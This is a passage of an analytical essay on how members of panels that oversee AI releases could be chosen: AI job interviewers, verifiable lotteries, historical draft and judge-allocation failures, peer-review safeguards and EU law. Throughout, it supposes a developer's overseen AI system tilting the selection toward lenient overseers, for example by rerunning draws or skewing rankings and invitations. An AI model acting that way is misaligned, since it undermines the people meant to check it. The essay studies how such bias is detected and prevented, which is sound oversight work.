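Dzieza described some of these workers' experiences in a feature for The Verge and New York Magazine. In the Chinese version, *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026), an AI called "Melvin", which has a male voice, interviews an unemployed writer called Katya and asks specific questions about her résumé. She later gets work writing questions for a chatbot, along with ideal answers and detailed criteria for judging answers. Her managers refer to the company whose AI she is training only as "the client". When that project ends abruptly, she moves to another, where she grades real users' conversations with a chatbot for qualities such as tone. According to the article, OpenAI and Anthropic have been clients of Mercor, which says about 30,000 professionals work through its platform each week.

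The platform micro1 recruits in a similar way. A listing on AITraining.jobs offers business experts $40 to $120 an hour to judge AI-written sales proposals and marketing campaigns. According to the listing, micro1's interviewer, Zara, will tailor its questions to the skills the role requires.

Outsiders know little about how these interviewers score people. Mercor's help page does not identify the model or explain how it weighs different answers, and Aka and colleagues report that micro1 treats its instructions to the model and its scoring method as proprietary. This matters because a developer's model could choose the people whose grades train its successor. If it gave higher scores to applicants who write or reason the way it does, that preference could pass into the next model. Neither company's published description shows whether this happens.

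### Expert panels and public panels

Merit is a proper reason for choosing an expert. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that the people who oversee an AI system need knowledge and skills that match the oversight task. For example, a panel that examines whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon needs members who understand biology.

AI interviews could help check such expertise. In the second experiment by Aka and colleagues, about 21 percent of the applicants who completed the interview had listed at least one required technical skill in which the AI found no proficiency. An independent expert who reviewed 60 recorded interviews agreed with the AI on 96 percent of judgements about whether applicants had shown a skill.

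The AI interview improves predictions less for people with more experience. Using past data from the platform, Aka and colleagues measured how often a prediction program would rank someone who passed the final interview above someone who failed it. Adding the AI interview raised that rate from 62 to 79 percent for junior candidates, but only from 78 to 86 percent for others. Senior specialists, who are obvious candidates for an expert oversight panel, usually have long records that organisers can examine without an AI interview.

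Experts also differ in more than technical skill. Two equally competent biologists may disagree about how much risk is acceptable, and an interview score that rewards agreeable answers could favour the more lenient one while appearing to measure competence.

A public panel has no comparable standard of merit, because its members are there to represent the public. Someone who writes awkwardly or knows little about AI has as much claim to a seat as anyone else. Sharoff (2026) notes in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* that institutions tend to have their own specialised language and may overlook contributions from people who do not use it. In one project he describes, between 92 and 96 percent of sentences in documents from the European Parliament and the United Nations needed simplifying. A model that ranked volunteers by how well they discussed AI policy would probably favour people already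 at ease with such language.

The good results from hiring therefore apply much more to expert panels than to public ones. Employers could check whether AI interviews led to better choices by seeing who passed a later test or stayed in the job. Organisers of a public panel have no similar way to tell which members are better, so even an accurate ranking would give them no reason to prefer one volunteer to another.

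## Making the draw checkable by outsiders

A public panel drawn by lot needs no ranking of volunteers, but outsiders still need to know that the draw was honest. If a developer's AI system runs the lottery for the 40-seat panel and announces the names, nobody can tell from the names alone whether they came from the first run of the published software or the thousandth.

### Fixing the quotas, code and pool first

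Selection software uses fixed steps to turn a random number, called a seed, into a panel, so the same seed, pool list, quotas and code always give the same panel. But if someone swaps two names on the list or raises a quota by one seat, the same seed may give a completely different panel. A person who already knows the seed can try such changes until the result suits them, without changing the seed.

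Organisers can prevent this by publishing the quotas, the code and a "fingerprint" of the pool list before the random number exists. The list itself stays private because it contains personal data. The fingerprint is a short string that a standard program, called a cryptographic hash function, calculates from the file containing the list. Changing a single letter in the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same fingerprint. Adding a long secret string to the file stops outsiders from testing guesses about who is on the list. After the draw, an auditor can check the file against the fingerprint and contact some of the volunteers to confirm that they exist.

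American draft officials took a similar precaution in 1917. They announced men's serial numbers several days before the drawing, to counter suspicions that they would hand out favourable numbers afterwards (Fienberg, *Randomization and Social Affairs*, 1971).

This step proves only that nobody changed the inputs later. Someone may already have left people off the list, as happened with several American jury databases, or chosen the quotas to get a particular result.

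### A public lottery over listed panels

Algorithms such as LEXIMIN give each possible panel its own probability of being chosen, for example 1.37 percent. Spectators can't watch a computer pick a panel and confirm that it used those probabilities. *Fair Sortition Made Transparent* (Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia, 2021) studies a way around this. The organisers convert the probabilities into a list of 1,000 equally likely entries, in which a panel with a probability of 1.37 percent appears 13 or 14 times. They number the entries from 000 to 999 and publish the list with the names of the panel members removed. Then they draw each of the three digits from a lottery machine in public.

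A volunteer who appears on 62 of the 1,000 panels can count those panels and see that their own chance of selection is 6.2 percent. Organisers in Michigan selected an assembly in much this way in 2020, and Baharav and Flanigan report that such lotteries are used in practice, usually with 1,000 panels.

Rounding the probabilities to multiples of 1/1,000 slightly changes people's chances. Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia proved that for a panel of *k* people and a list of *m* panels, a program can always find a list that satisfies the following limit for every volunteer at once:

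|chance on the list − original chance| ≤ k / m

With 40 seats and 1,000 panels, the limit is four percentage points, which is a lot when the average chance is 10 percent. Drawing a fourth ball allows 10,000 panels and cuts the limit to 0.4 points.

Rounding did much less harm in real pools than in the worst case. Across 11 real pools, with lists of 1,000 panels, the most precise rounding method lowered the smallest chance of selection by at most 0.21 percentage points. Two simpler methods lowered it by at most 0.66 and 0.91 points. Baharav and Flanigan found that rounding also does little or no harm under Goldilocks, their rule for limiting both very high and very low chances.

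A public lottery proves that each volunteer had the chance of selection shown in the list, but not that the list is fair. Suppose one volunteer appears on all 1,000 panels. The quotas may require it because nobody else has a feature they call for, or the organisers may have wanted that person on the panel. Flanigan and colleagues acknowledge that spectators can't tell these cases apart without checking the optimisation program. Counting appearances also doesn't show whether the list puts people with the same views on the same panels, which only a survey of the volunteers could show.

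MaxEntropy, which makes every valid panel equally likely, needs a different kind of list, because there are far too many valid panels to round their probabilities. De Azevedo and Gölz instead have the program draw *m* panels independently and publish those. If the pool has *n* people, then with probability at least 1 − δ, no one's chance on the list differs from the true chance by more than:

√[(ln(2n) + ln(1/δ)) / (2m)]

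For a pool of 1,000 and a list of 10,000 panels, this limits the error to 2.5 percentage points with 99 percent confidence. The error shrinks only with the square root of the list's length, as in an opinion poll, so a sampled list must be much longer than a rounded one to be as accurate. The table compares the two guarantees for 40 seats and 400 volunteers.

| Panels on the list | Rounded list, largest error | Sampled list, largest error with 99% confidence |
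|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 points | 7.5 points |
| 10,000 | 0.4 points | 2.4 points |
| 100,000 | 0.04 points | 0.8 points |

If the program samples properly, drawing 10,000 panels and then picking one at random is equivalent to drawing a single panel. But spectators see only the final pick. A selector could privately produce many properly sampled lists and publish the most favourable one, although this would help it little because such large lists differ little in their share of favourable panels. In a plain lottery from an evenly split pool of 400, choosing the best of 1,000 such lists, each with 1,000 panels, would raise the chance of at least 21 approvers from about 43 to about 48 percent, even if the selector knew everyone's views. A selector that filled the list by hand, however, could make approval certain. To prevent that, the organisers have to generate the list from a public random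 number, so that anyone can reproduce it.

### Randomness that nobody controls

A selector can bias the panel even with a fair algorithm by rerunning it in private and announcing the panel it prefers. In the earlier example of 400 volunteers, a selector that knows who the 200 approvers are can get a majority of approvers more than 99 percent of the time by choosing from ten draws, compared with about 43 percent with a single draw.

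Commit-and-reveal is a way for parties who distrust one another to produce a single random number together. For an oversight panel, they might be the developer, a group critical of it and a court clerk:

1. Each party secretly picks a long random number.
2. Each publishes the fingerprint of its number, which commits it to that number without disclosing it.
3. Once all the fingerprints are public, the parties reveal their numbers, and anyone can check them against the fingerprints.
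4. Someone adds up the numbers. The last three digits of the sum decide which of the 1,000 panels wins.

If even one party picks its number at random and keeps it secret until the others have committed, the last three digits are random whatever the others chose. The numbers have to be long, because anyone could work out a three-digit number from its fingerprint by calculating the fingerprints of all 1,000 possibilities and finding the match.

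The last party to reveal its number can work out the result before anyone else and, if it dislikes the panel, refuse to disclose the number. If the organisers then start again, that party gets a second draw, and in the example above its chance of getting a majority rises from 43 to 68 percent. Organisers could require each party to leave a sealed copy of its number with a notary, who would open it if the party refused to disclose it.

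A randomness beacon is a public service that publishes a new random number at fixed times, such as once a minute. Organisers could use one as follows:

1. When they publish the quotas, code and fingerprint of the pool, they also name a future number, such as the first one after noon on 1 June.
2. At that time, the beacon publishes the number with a digital signature, so that nobody can later substitute another.
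3. The organisers feed the number into the selection software as its seed. An auditor with the pool list can do the same and should get the same panel.

This leaves the organisers only one draw, provided they have also said in advance what happens if the beacon fails. The beacon's operator might still know a number early or choose it. If the organisers combined the beacon's number with numbers from a commit-and-reveal round, or with balls from a lottery machine, a cheat would have to control every source.

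If anyone with the inputs can repeat the draw, it matters little whether a clerk or the overseen AI system ran the software. Repeating the run is not enough when a learned model ranks volunteers, because it could at most confirm that the model produced the ranking, not that the ranking was fair.

### The 1970 draft lottery

A draw held in public can still fail to be random. On December 1, 1969, American officials drew 366 capsules, one for each possible birthday, to decide the order in which young men would face the draft in 1970. According to a newspaper account that Fienberg quotes, two officers loaded the capsules into a box month by month and pushed each new month into the earlier ones with a cardboard divider, so they mixed the January capsules with others 11 times but the December capsules only once. Nobody stirred the capsules after pouring them into the bowl, and the people drawing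 them mostly took them from the top.

Men born late in the year were much more likely to get low numbers, which meant an early call-up. The Harvard Crimson (1969) reported that the average number was 225.8 for March birthdays and 121.5 for December ones. Starr (1997), in *Nonrandom Risk*, shows that 109 of the 183 dates in the second half of the year received a number in the lower half, compared with 74 of the 183 in the first half. A fair lottery would produce a gap that large less than once in 2,000 draws. The redesigned lottery for 1971 had no such pattern.

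Officials made a similar mistake in 1940, when they poured in capsules in batches of about 100 and no serial number between 300 and 600 came up in the first 2,400 draws. But local draft boards had shuffled the men's registration cards before numbering them, so the poor mixing did not favour any kind of man. In 1970 the capsules carried birthdays, which officials could not assign at random. Organisers of a panel lottery can take the 1940 precaution by using a separate random source to decide which panel gets which number. A faulty lottery machine would still favour certain numbers, but nobody could have arranged for those numbers to belong to lenient panels.

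### Capping each person's chance

An expert panel needs members who suit the task, so a plain lottery may not be appropriate. Computer science conferences have a similar problem when they assign reviewers to papers. Reviewers usually say which papers they would like, and some have used these requests to approve a friend's paper or reject a rival's. Standard software picks the assignment with the best total fit between reviewers and papers, so a reviewer who understands how it works may be able to get a particular paper.

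Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, put a ceiling on the probability of each assignment. Let S(r, p) measure how well reviewer *r* fits paper *p*, and let F(r, p) be the probability that *r* gets *p*. Their program maximises the expected total fit:

the sum, over all reviewers and papers, of S(r, p) × F(r, p)

It does so under three conditions:

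- F(r, p) lies between 0 and Q(r, p), the ceiling the organisers set for that pair.
- For each reviewer, the probabilities add up to no more than the number of papers one person may review.
- For each paper, they add up to exactly the number of reviewers it needs.

This is a linear program, a type of problem computers solve quickly. A second step draws an actual assignment according to these probabilities. If every paper needs three reviewers and no probability may exceed 50 percent, each paper has at least six possible reviewers.

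Jecmen and colleagues tested the method on data from a 2018 machine-learning conference with 2,435 reviewers and 911 papers. With a cap of 50 percent, it kept 90.8 percent of the best possible fit. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026) reports measured losses of 5 to 15 percent in assignment quality from such caps.

Jecmen and colleagues also simulated a dishonest reviewer who asked to review one paper and declined all the others. Under the standard software, the reviewer with the eighth-best fit for a paper never got it when making no requests but always got it by cheating. Even the reviewer ranked 100th succeeded more than a quarter of the time. The new method capped the success rate at 50 percent, however cleverly a reviewer lied. Nobody can measure how much cheating it prevents at a real conference, because the organisers don't know who is cheating.

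Conference organisers have since adopted the method and choose the ceiling themselves, according to *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023). The paper also explains that, because the assignments are partly random with known probabilities, researchers can use them to estimate how well other assignment rules would have worked.

A 50 percent ceiling on each candidate's chance of selection would do little to stop a selector from filling an oversight panel with lenient people. Conferences want to keep a particular reviewer away from a particular paper, but such a selector doesn't need any particular person. With 40 seats and 400 candidates, it could give the 80 people it rated most lenient a 50 percent chance each. If its ratings had a correlation of 0.3 with actual leniency, 67 percent of the panel would approve on average, compared with 71 percent without a ceiling.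 To make much difference, the ceiling has to be close to the average chance of 10 percent, which leaves little room to select for expertise.

The method can also keep certain people, such as reviewers from the same institution, from serving together. Jecmen and colleagues divided the reviewers into random groups of 15, barred members of the same group from sharing a paper, and found no further loss of fit. Organisers of an expert panel could use this to avoid seating several people from one company. But setting a separate limit for every pair of people makes the problem NP-hard, so organisers can't count on a program to solve it.

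### Poland's software for assigning judges

In January 2018 Poland's justice ministry began using software to assign court cases to judges at random. The media soon reported that in politically sensitive trials the software had repeatedly assigned the same judge to cases about the same person, according to Moje Państwo Foundation's *Algorithm of the System of Random Allocation of Cases finally disclosed!* (2021). This could have happened by chance, but outsiders had no way to check.

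The foundation spent four years in court to find out how the software worked. A Warsaw court ruled in 2018 that the algorithm was not public information, but the Supreme Administrative Court overturned that decision. The ministry then published 46 pages of text and diagrams. Joanna Mazur notes in *Random Case Allocation System Algorithm as Public Information* that the higher court did not decide whether the source code was public too. Sieć Obywatelska Watchdog, a transparency group, sued separately for the code and lost because the court thought disclosure would threaten security (*Mysterious random judge allocation algorithm*).

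Jan Żankowski, an engineer who reviewed the 46 pages for the foundation, thought they were clear enough for a programmer to write a working version. But he warned that the ministry's computer might run altered code, or that someone might repeat a draw until they got the result they wanted. He thought the public could fully trust the system only if the ministry also disclosed the inputs, such as the list of judges, and used a public source of randomness, such as the national lottery results. He also asked who controlled a setting labelled "Exclude from the draw".

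Audits found faults that a description of the algorithm would not have revealed. Joanna Mazur quotes the Supreme Audit Office's conclusion that missing functions had kept the project from allocating cases randomly and evenly. The deputy justice minister, Dariusz Mazur (2025), told parliament that serious errors in the first year had significantly affected which judges got which cases. He listed nine later faults, none of which he considered critical. One occasionally sent a case through the draw twice. Another let users reduce a three-judge panel to a single judge through a particular sequence of steps, although the ministry knew of no court where this had happened. The ministry had also commissioned a security audit that included the source code and was due to finish in January 2026.

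By then the government had decided to rely less on the software. The justice minister, Waldemar Żurek, alleged that one person in the ministry had been able to determine who got which case, 300Polityka's *Żurek* (2025) reported. He cited IT specialists, not an audit. Under his new rules, the software still draws the lead judge in a three-judge case, but court officials can choose the other two. Żurek said they would follow a clear procedure, while Brussels Signal's *Polish Government ends random selection of judges for court cases* (2025) described their power as discretionary.

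The dispute also reached the EU's Court of Justice. A Warsaw court's governing body had released a judge from cases already assigned to her, and the software drew a replacement. According to EU Law Radar's *Case C-159/25, Rowicz*, the referring court's concerns included the secret source code and the judge's release, which it considered unlawful. On October 15, 2026, the Court of Justice ruled that a court composed this way still counted as an independent and impartial tribunal. Rzeczpospolita's *System Losowego Przydziału Spraw nie jest idealny* (2026) reports that the Court also said the system should follow transparent rules that exclude arbitrary use and unauthorised interference.

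EU Law Radar argued before the ruling that a random draw can disguise an improper removal, because the result looks random even though someone intervened one step earlier. The same could happen on an oversight panel if a developer could remove a strict member without giving reasons.

### Surveying the pool and the panel

Outsiders can check every step of a draw and still not know whether the pool was already skewed or the quotas covered the right features. A survey could help with both. Before the draw, a body with no ties to the developer or the selector would ask all the volunteers and a random sample of the public the same questions, such as whether they would approve the release, how far they trust the developer and how dangerous they think AI is.

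Since the panel members come from the pool, the survey body would already have their answers and could make several comparisons:

| Comparison | What a gap would point to |
|---|---|
| Public and pool | The invitations, or who chose to volunteer |
| Pool and expected panel, given the published chances | The quotas or the selection algorithm |
| Expected panel and actual panel | Luck, or a draw that did not follow the published chances |
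| Original panel and panel after replacements | Who left and who replaced them |

The survey would not have to be very large. If all 400 volunteers answer, a sample of about 800 members of the public would detect a five-point gap between the public and the pool about four times in five, with a 5 percent risk of finding a gap when none exists. A slightly slanted invitation letter produced a gap of that size in the earlier example. The sample could also be skewed, because people who answer surveys differ from those who don't. But a ten-minute questionnaire should put off fewer people than several weekends of meetings.

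The survey body should keep individual answers from the selector, which would also give volunteers less reason to lie. Withholding the answers becomes harder if the organisers respond to a gap by setting a quota on views, because the selection software then needs them. Sharing them is acceptable if the software is fixed and published and uses a public random number, but not if the selector has any discretion over whom to seat.

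Someone has to decide before the draw whether the panel should match the public on scepticism about AI, and whether some people, such as those whose jobs are most at risk, should have extra seats. A survey can't settle these questions, even if it shows that AI sceptics make up 50 percent of the public and only 45 percent of the pool. The organisers can publish the reasons for the decision along with the quotas.

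## Which parts of the choice to give to an AI, and who sets the rules

Even with an honest draw, someone has to write the invitations, set the quotas, judge expertise and fill vacancies. An AI system could do some of this work better than people. Whether it should do a particular task depends on how much judgement the task involves and whether the system or its developer has a stake in the panel's verdict.

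### The case for automation

People can bias panels too. The Irish recruiter filled seven seats through friends and family, whereas a lottery program would not select people through personal connections. Bagg argues that lotteries in general are especially hard to rig because they are so simple and transparent. Modern selection software is more complicated than drawing names from a hat, so it has this advantage only if outsiders can repeat the draw.

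Automation would save little money on the draw itself, which usually takes a computer minutes. Letters, phone calls and staff time cost far more, so an AI model would be most useful in outreach. It could translate invitations, answer questions from people unsure about volunteering, and remind them of deadlines.

Translation could also help people take part once they are on the panel. In Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, a 40-person citizens' assembly deliberated in seven languages. An AI tool produced summaries in members' own languages, and facilitators reviewed them before members received them. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a good use of the technology, although one of its authors co-founded the company that makes the tool. Promising such help in the invitation might make people who don't speak the main language more willing to accept.

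Some proposals would need so many panels that organisers could hardly manage without software. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* calls for parallel juries on safety, the economic transition, rights and the global commons, plus a "meta-jury" to resolve conflicts between them. If each had 40 seats and needed 20,000 invitations, as in the invented example, a single round would take 100,000 letters. Outsiders need to survey about five panels to detect a ten-point tilt reliably, so they could do it in one round if the same selector had filled all five juries.

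AI might make selection less necessary. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that AI summaries can let tens of thousands of people take part while keeping discussions in small groups, and that this addresses the limited representativeness of small panels. But larger numbers reduce only the errors that come from luck. The slanted invitation described earlier gave a 40-seat panel about a 69 percent chance of approving the release. If 10,000 volunteers with the same leanings (55 percent for approval) all voted, they would approve it practically every time, because the expected result would be 5,500 to 4,500 and luck would typically shift it by only about 50 votes.

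### What automation could take away

Chwalisz and colleagues, most of whom work at the research institute DemocracyNext, argue that assemblies do more than produce recommendations. They also give people practice in skills such as listening, reasoning and reaching a shared judgement. The cost of automating a task therefore depends on how much of that practice it removes:

- Transcription, translation and scheduling cost almost nothing, because participants learn little from them.
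- A first summary of a discussion, or a filtered list of questions for experts, takes away some practice but may be worth it if participants can revise the result.
- Automating facilitation, or the work of making sense of a discussion together, removes the activity that makes it deliberation.

They borrow the scientist David Krakauer's test of whether people keep an ability after the tool is gone. For example, someone who has trained with an abacus can still do arithmetic without it.

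By this test, panel members lose nothing when software runs the lottery. Organisers might lose more by handing recruitment to a model. A teacher and a law student uncovered gaps in American jury lists because they paid attention to who had been called. Staff who had left recruitment to a model for years might no longer know what a normal pool looked like.

An AI could also replace the panel members. Chwalisz and colleagues describe proposals for "AI agents" that would represent people in simulated debates, and a platform that builds synthetic populations from behavioural data and queries them. They object that a synthetic population "learns nothing, listens to no one". It would also predict a real panel's decisions poorly, given how weakly the digital twins' answers matched those of the people they copied. If the developer's model simulated the panel, the developer would in effect be judging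 itself.

Bagg's argument for lotteries gives another reason to keep learned models out of the selection of members. He argues that a body can resist corruption without being representative. Most historical lotteries drew from small, unrepresentative groups, yet they still stopped factions from putting their own people in office. A learned model with discretion over who serves could therefore make a panel more representative but less independent.

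Bagg names three protections that come from choosing ordinary people by lot, and a model that ranked volunteers by suitability could weaken them all:

1. **Nobody can influence who is chosen.** With a ranking, whoever trains or instructs the model can.
2. **Members have no career at stake.** Officials may hope for a job in the industry they regulate. A model that favoured relevant experience would select more people with such hopes.
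3. **Members don't share the blind spots of a political class.** A model that rewarded fluent answers about policy would bring back people who do.

Bagg would also make service compulsory for the people drawn, as it is for jurors. That would remove much of the need for persuasive invitations, which is one of the main reasons to use a learned model.

Human recruiters may be biased too, and they were less consistent than the AI interviewer in the Philippines, but a model's consistency also means that its bias doesn't average out. Suppose ten recruiters each fill four of the 40 seats, and each has an independent bias of ten percentage points towards approval or refusal. Some of these biases cancel, leaving a typical tilt of 10/√10, or about three points. If one model with a ten-point bias fills all 40 seats, the panel has the full ten-point tilt, and so will the next panel the model selects.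 The advantage of using several recruiters shrinks if they share a bias, for example because the same company trained them. Organisers can also test a model on thousands of invented volunteers before using it, which they can't do with a recruiter.

Using AI could also put people off. Chwalisz and colleagues warn that where distrust of AI is high, introducing it could undermine trust in the whole process. They compare it to electronic voting, which is technically possible but has met cultural resistance. The risk is greater for a panel that judges AI, because the people put off may be the most sceptical about a release, as with compulsory AI interviews.

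### Four ways to fill the seats

A company can appoint the panel itself, as OpenAI's board did when it chose the members of its safety committee. Meta appointed its Oversight Board, which hears appeals over posts on Facebook and Instagram, less directly. It picked the first four co-chairs in 2020, then chose the other founding members with them. Company appointment can be quick and can bring in people with rare expertise, but it also gives the company the most control over who judges it. Having an AI draw up the shortlist would add to that control if the company chose the AI's instructions.

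A public body can appoint the members of an oversight panel. The European Union's AI Act, for example, provides for a scientific panel that can alert the EU's AI Office to risks from general-purpose models. The European Commission selects the panel's experts, who must be independent of AI providers. This takes the choice away from developers, though they may still lobby the Commission.

In 2024 Taiwan's government used a public lottery to convene an assembly on fraudulent online advertising, much of which used AI-generated fakes. Tang, then the country's digital minister, recounts that the government sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers and chose 447 people to match the wider population. They sat at tables of ten, and an idea went forward only if its supporter convinced the other nine. AI helped facilitate the discussion but did not take part in it. The government controlled the selection,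 which would be a weakness if the panel had to judge the government's own use of AI.

In *The contested role of AI ethics boards in smart societies*, Conti and Seele propose choosing the members of AI ethics boards by a "qualified informed lottery", a two-step method that combines selection by lot with the participation and deliberation typical of citizens' assemblies. They want to reduce industry's influence over boards that critics regard as a façade, and to give the public a larger role than expert-led reforms do.

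Any lottery limited to qualified people also gives power to whoever decides who qualifies. In the example of 400 applicants for 40 seats, suppose a model's scores correlate at 0.3 with leniency. If only the 80 highest scorers enter the lottery, the panel tilts as far as a selector could tilt it under the 50 percent ceiling described earlier, and approval gets at least 21 votes about 98 percent of the time. If the screen removes only the lowest-scoring quarter, average approval is about 55 percent, and the chance of at least 21 votes is roughly 70 percent. A pass mark that most applicants can meet is therefore much safer than a shortlist of the highest scorers, though even that pass mark can change the outcome.

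| Design | Who controls the choice | Where an AI could tilt it |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment by the company | The company | Shortlists and interviews |
| Appointment by a public body | Officials, whom companies may lobby | Shortlists and interviews |
| Lot among the public | Chance, within the pool and quotas | Invitations and replacements |
| Qualified informed lottery | Whoever defines "qualified", then chance | The qualification test |

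### The 2026 proposals

Calls for randomly chosen citizens to help govern AI are several years old. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) made the general case in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*. An article by Democracy Without Borders proposed an assembly of people from around the world to replace or join OpenAI's appointed board.

In August 2026 the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposed a faster, three-stage plan in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. Companies would first use their chatbots to ask people worldwide what AI should and should never do, and AI models would turn the answers into a draft statement within months. People would then debate the draft online in groups with AI facilitators. Finally, local and national citizens' assemblies would feed into a global one. Landemore sees the United Nations as the natural body to convene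 it.

The first stage has no selection by lot. The participants would be chatbot users who chose to answer, so they would be drawn from the companies' customers rather than a population register. Landemore accepts that they might be unrepresentative, but replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women and that later generations corrected this. The comparison fits an interim statement of principles better than a decision to release a model, because a released model may do harm before anyone corrects the exclusion. People who avoid chatbots also probably differ from users on the question at issue.

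Landemore also warns that the models are not neutral. The Economist compared 25 leading models with surveys from 88 countries and found that some appeared more secular or individualist than any society surveyed. People are meant to correct the draft in the later stages, but AI companies would still collect and summarise the public's views on how to govern AI. Even without choosing anyone, they would have some of the influence of a company that chooses its own overseers.

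In September Landemore and Audrey Tang, now Taiwan's cyber ambassador, proposed an assembly on how fast to develop the most advanced AI. They compare the race between companies and countries to a "stag hunt", a game in which hunters do best if they all pursue a stag together, but one who expects the others to leave will hunt a hare instead. Similarly, a laboratory might prefer a shared slowdown to racing, but it will race if it doesn't trust its rivals to slow down.

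Landemore and Tang argue that the way out requires verification and a witness all sides find credible. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators access to their systems. But these evaluators can't reassure a rival company or government if the laboratories bring them in and set the risk thresholds they use. The proposed assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of laboratories and national governments.

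The assembly's selector would have to meet the same standard. If one company's model chose the members, that company's competitors would have little reason to trust the assembly, even if the choice was fair. Other countries would be just as suspicious if a national government made the choice. The United Nations, which Landemore suggested as convener in August, could oversee the selection. Published lottery software would let each side check the draw. Rivals would find it much harder to agree on a learned model that ranked people.

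People also disagree about what an assembly should decide. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) separates four tasks. Assemblies are well suited to saying what a society values and how much risk it will accept. They can also review afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. They are poorly suited to diagnosing technical incidents, which takes speed and specialised knowledge and may involve information too dangerous to share widely. In an emergency, officials should respond within limits an assembly has set in advance.

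Bagg would object to the first of these tasks, at least for a panel with binding power, because he wants citizens only to judge particular cases against a set standard. They would hear advocates for both sides, each with a reason to expose the other's omissions, so the organisers would have less influence over what the citizens hear.

The two views imply different ways to select members. If a panel sets the acceptable level of risk, it needs to reflect the public's attitudes to risk, so a quota based on those attitudes may be worth its drawbacks. If the panel only checks whether a developer has met a standard, independence matters more than an exact cross-section of the public. Technical diagnosis calls for experts, and a learned model is more useful here because it can test relevant skills. Neither Xiyue's division of tasks nor Bagg's gives an AI any part in choosing the members.

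A wider campaign, Citizens' Track on AI, wants to put community assemblies and global citizen deliberation at the centre of international AI governance. In September 2026 it was designing community assemblies. Many local organisers would presumably run the selection, so shared software would help them, but a shared learned model could introduce the same bias into all their selections.

### Doubts about legitimacy

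The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy has focused too much on random selection and deliberation. It recommends studying enduring democratic publics instead, and how AI might change the feedback they depend on. An assembly normally dissolves after making its recommendations, whereas longer-lived groups, such as parties and unions, can keep up pressure on a company or government that ignores them.

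A related objection is that nobody elected the panel. Bagg acknowledges that elections give opponents of a decision a clear way to change it, and that organised parties can resist attacks on democracy. People who dislike a panel's verdict can't vote its members out. A panel with a narrow task under an ordinary law partly avoids the objection, because voters can elect politicians who will change the law.

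Fair selection also can't make up for a panel's lack of power. If a developer is free to ignore the panel, balanced membership may only make the developer look more accountable than it is. Conti and Seele want to solve the same problem of façade for ethics boards. Before organisers spend money on a better way of choosing members, they should therefore settle what happens when the panel refuses a release.

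### Dividing the work

The division below is a judgement based on the evidence so far. "The overseen system" includes closely related systems, such as another model from the same developer.

| Task | Fixed software | Learned model | The overseen system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register | Draw names at random | Flag possible gaps for staff to check | No role |
| Quotas | Test whether the pool can meet them | Show their likely effects | No role |
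| Outreach | Draw addresses and schedule letters | Draft and translate, with human approval | No role |
| Draw | Run it | No role | No role needed |
| Replacement | Draw an ordered reserve list | Estimate how many alternates to hold | No role |
| Expert vetting | Check formal requirements | Help test skills, with human review | No role in scoring |

A learned model could spot duplicate or outdated entries in the register that a simple program would miss. It might make more mistakes about people who move often or whose names have several spellings, so it should only flag entries. If it could delete them, nobody would know whom to ask about the missing people.

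A model could estimate which features are most closely related to people's views on AI, but neither that estimate nor a survey can settle whether to use quotas to balance the panel on those features. The selector should not make that decision, because one extra quota can change everyone's chance of being selected.

The risk in outreach is a persuasive letter that appeals more to one side. Detecting this by comparing two versions would take a very large sample. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point difference in approval between the volunteers each version attracts, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, organisers would need about 1,570 volunteers per version, or about 157,000 letters in total at a 2 percent acceptance rate. The 400 volunteers from an ordinary mailing of 20,000 would reliably reveal only a gap of about 14 points or more. It is therefore safer to have both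 the developer and its critics approve one plain letter, and to reuse it for later panels.

A learned model adds nothing to a lottery for choosing panel members. The AI system being overseen could run the draw using software that outsiders can check, but a clerk could do the same job without raising suspicion.

To replace members who leave, organisers can draw an ordered reserve list together with the panel, with a separate list for each group if quotas require it. The next suitable person on the list then takes the empty seat, so nobody has to choose. A learned model could help decide how long the list should be, since a bad estimate would at worst leave seats empty or alternates unused.

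Expert vetting is the part of the choice best suited to a learned model, because skills can be tested and AI interviews have helped recruiters judge them. A person should review the results, everyone who passes should enter a lottery, and the model should not see candidates' answers about acceptable risk. The AI system being overseen should not score the candidates, even though it might know the technical material best. If it only wrote the test questions, it could still favour people who already accept its developer's methods.

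Fixed software therefore has the widest role, although its errors can affect thousands of people at once, as the jury cases showed. A learned model is most useful where people can check each result or where its mistakes don't decide who gets a seat. The overseen system's conflict of interest outweighs the main argument for using it, which is convenience. The system may be the most capable model available, and the developer can supply it at little cost.

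A neutral replacement may be hard to find, since most leading models come from a few companies. A competitor's model could have been trained or instructed to prefer strict overseers for a rival, or lenient ones for the whole industry. Auditors could at least run a model themselves if its weights were openly available, although its developer may also have an interest in the outcome.

### What EU law requires

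The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or education, but it does not require a public panel to approve a release. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act lets the organisation choose those people and does not require it to do so without AI.

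How far the Act covers AI in selection depends largely on the role:

- **Fixed lottery software** probably falls outside it. The Act's introductory text excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people.
- **A learned model that evaluates candidates for a job** is normally high-risk, and so is one that assigns tasks to workers based on their personal traits. A company that used such a model to pick employees as overseers would probably be covered. A paid seat on an expert panel might count as work too, but a short term on a citizens' assembly is a less clear case.
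- **The overseen system** has no category of its own. The Act does not separately prohibit a system from helping to choose its own overseers.

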